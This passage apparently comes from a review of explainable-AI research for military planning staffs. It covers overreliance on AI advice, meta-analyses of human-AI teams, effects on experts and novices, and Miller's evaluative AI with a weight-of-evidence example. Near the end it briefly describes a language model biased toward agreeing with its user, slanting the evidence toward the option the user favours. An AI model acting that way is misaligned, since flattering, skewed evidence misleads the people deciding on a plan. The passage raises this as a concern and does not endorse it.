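Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a reason for some of the mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their account, people check an AI system's advice only if doing so seems worth the effort. In their experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations that made checking easier reduced how often people followed bad advice on hard mazes. They made little difference on easy mazes, where people could already check the answer quickly.

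A path drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall. A commander can likewise check the claim "The northern bridge cannot carry loaded trucks" if she can call the engineers, but "This route has the highest expected score" gives her nothing to check. In the convoy experiments, participants could compare RoboLeader's reason with messages from headquarters, which may be why a short reason worked so well. Knowing a report's age gave them more to think about but no way to tell whether the report was still true.

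This account also helps explain why the Lincoln Laboratory participants did badly. The specification contained every rule, but finding the plan that violated it took as much effort as solving the problem. A complete and accurate description of a system doesn't necessarily make the system easier to check.

Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the user's beliefs. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues published experiments in 2019 that tested such explanations on people in a mock search-and-rescue mission. Experiments like these can show whether an explanation helps people see why a good plan is good. But the method treats the system's model as correct, so they don't test whether people notice when the system's facts are wrong. To test that, researchers would have to give some participants a false correction, such as an out-of-date report about a bridge, and a realistic chance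 to discover the error.

Research outside the military gives little reason to expect that explanations will reliably improve decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, and explanations from the system made no significant difference.

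That average covers tasks from spotting fake reviews to diagnosing disease, so it can't show that explanations of plans are useless. Many of the explanations in such experiments highlight words or parts of an image, which people can seldom use to prove an answer wrong. The comparison is also demanding, because a team could do worse than an excellent planning system alone and still do much better than the staff would have done without it. Armed forces also need people to review plans for other reasons, including legal responsibility, so they still have to find out which explanations improve that review.

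### Experts, novices and time pressure

Explanations can hurt the performance of people who already know what they're doing. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) had people work with an AI partner in the computer game Minecraft and showed some of them information about how it made its decisions. Novices benefited from explanations that helped them understand what was happening, though the added mental effort could also burden them. Experts did worse with explanations than without. The researchers concluded that for experts, the effort of paying attention to the explanation outweighed its benefit.

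The result supports Wood's worry about explanations in combat, since participants had to keep acting while they read. A staff with a day to plan would lose less by reading. The experts also knew the game well and may have needed little help predicting a partner's behavior. Likewise, an experienced logistics officer would skip an explanation of why trucks need fuel but might badly need to know that a bridge failed its inspection last week.

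Expertise can help people understand the content of an explanation and still make them overconfident, as it did in the Lincoln Laboratory experiment. Military officers are experts in operations but usually novices in AI, so neither the Minecraft novices nor the Minecraft experts represent them well. No published experiment seems to have had serving officers judge both good and bad machine-made courses of action, with and without explanations. The US Army's trials at Fort Polk and its staff college didn't test this, because the tools there didn't devise the plan.

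Experiments with experienced soldiers have addressed related questions. In one described by Barnes and colleagues, nine people with combat experience in the Israeli military played ground commanders and exchanged annotated images with a drone operator. They found the images useful, but the experiment concerned communication during a mission, not decisions about whether to accept a plan.

### Evidence for and against the commander's own options

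In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argues that part of the problem is that systems usually recommend an answer and then defend it. Once people have an answer, they tend either to accept it without much thought or to dismiss it. Even a truthful explanation directs their attention to the system's choice instead of the options they were considering.

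Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the user names an option and the system gives the evidence for and against it. The user can then ask about another option, and the system doesn't have to recommend any of them. If the convoy's commander asked about the northern road, the system would report that it is shorter but that its bridge cannot carry loaded trucks. For the southern road, it would report that the road is open but takes 7 hours. The commander would then choose between them herself.

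One way to measure evidence is to compare how likely it would be if the option were good with how likely it would be if the option were bad. The *weight* of evidence $e$ for a hypothesis $h$ is

$$W(h : e) = \log_2 \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

Let $h$ be "the convoy can reach the depot by the northern road within 8 hours," and let $e$ be an engineer's report of a weak bridge. Suppose engineers file such a report for 5 percent of the routes that turn out to be passable in time and 80 percent of those that don't. The weight is $\log_2(0.05/0.8) = -4$, so the report multiplies the odds against the northern road by 16. A positive weight would favor the road.

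Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system based on this measure in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants judged the prices of houses. Some received a recommendation with an explanation, some an explanation alone, and some could examine evidence for and against each possible answer. The last group made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system. But they under-relied on it slightly more than people who received a recommendation, meaning they more often failed to use it when it would have helped.

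That result is promising, but a house price is much simpler than a plan. A participant can weigh the same few facts for every price range. A course of action may involve hundreds of connected decisions, and evidence against one part may no longer apply if the staff changes another. For instance, the weak bridge is a strong reason against driving north immediately, but not against strengthening the bridge first. The system also needs reliable probabilities, which are hard to obtain for an enemy's behavior.

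Still, Miller's approach fits a military staff unusually well, because officers already compare several courses of action. Some of the methods for symbolic planners could supply the evidence. When the commander asks about the northern road, Krarup and colleagues' software can produce the best plan that uses it. That plan takes 10 hours, which is evidence against her idea that doesn't depend on a justification of the system's own plan. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' study already compared two plans, though the interface showed which one the agent preferred.

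Evaluative AI could also make a language model less likely to just agree with its user, if the system had to give the evidence against every option, including the one the user favored. But if the commander favored the northern road, a model biased toward agreement could still list three strong arguments for it and one trivial argument against it. The evidence would have to come from checked sources, such as the planner's written model or an engineer's report, and not from whatever the language model generated to sound balanced.

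A bigger drawback is that people can ask only about options they have thought of. The staff might not think of anything like the queen's retreat that AlphaZero found, and a system that assessed only their ideas would never mention it. The system could instead add its own plan to the staff's list without identifying it, then present the evidence for and against every plan. Officers could then discover an unexpected plan but could not approve it merely because the software had recommended it. If the planner was usually right, though, they would lose useful information by not knowing which plan it recommended. Nobody seems to have tested whether a staff would choose better this way.
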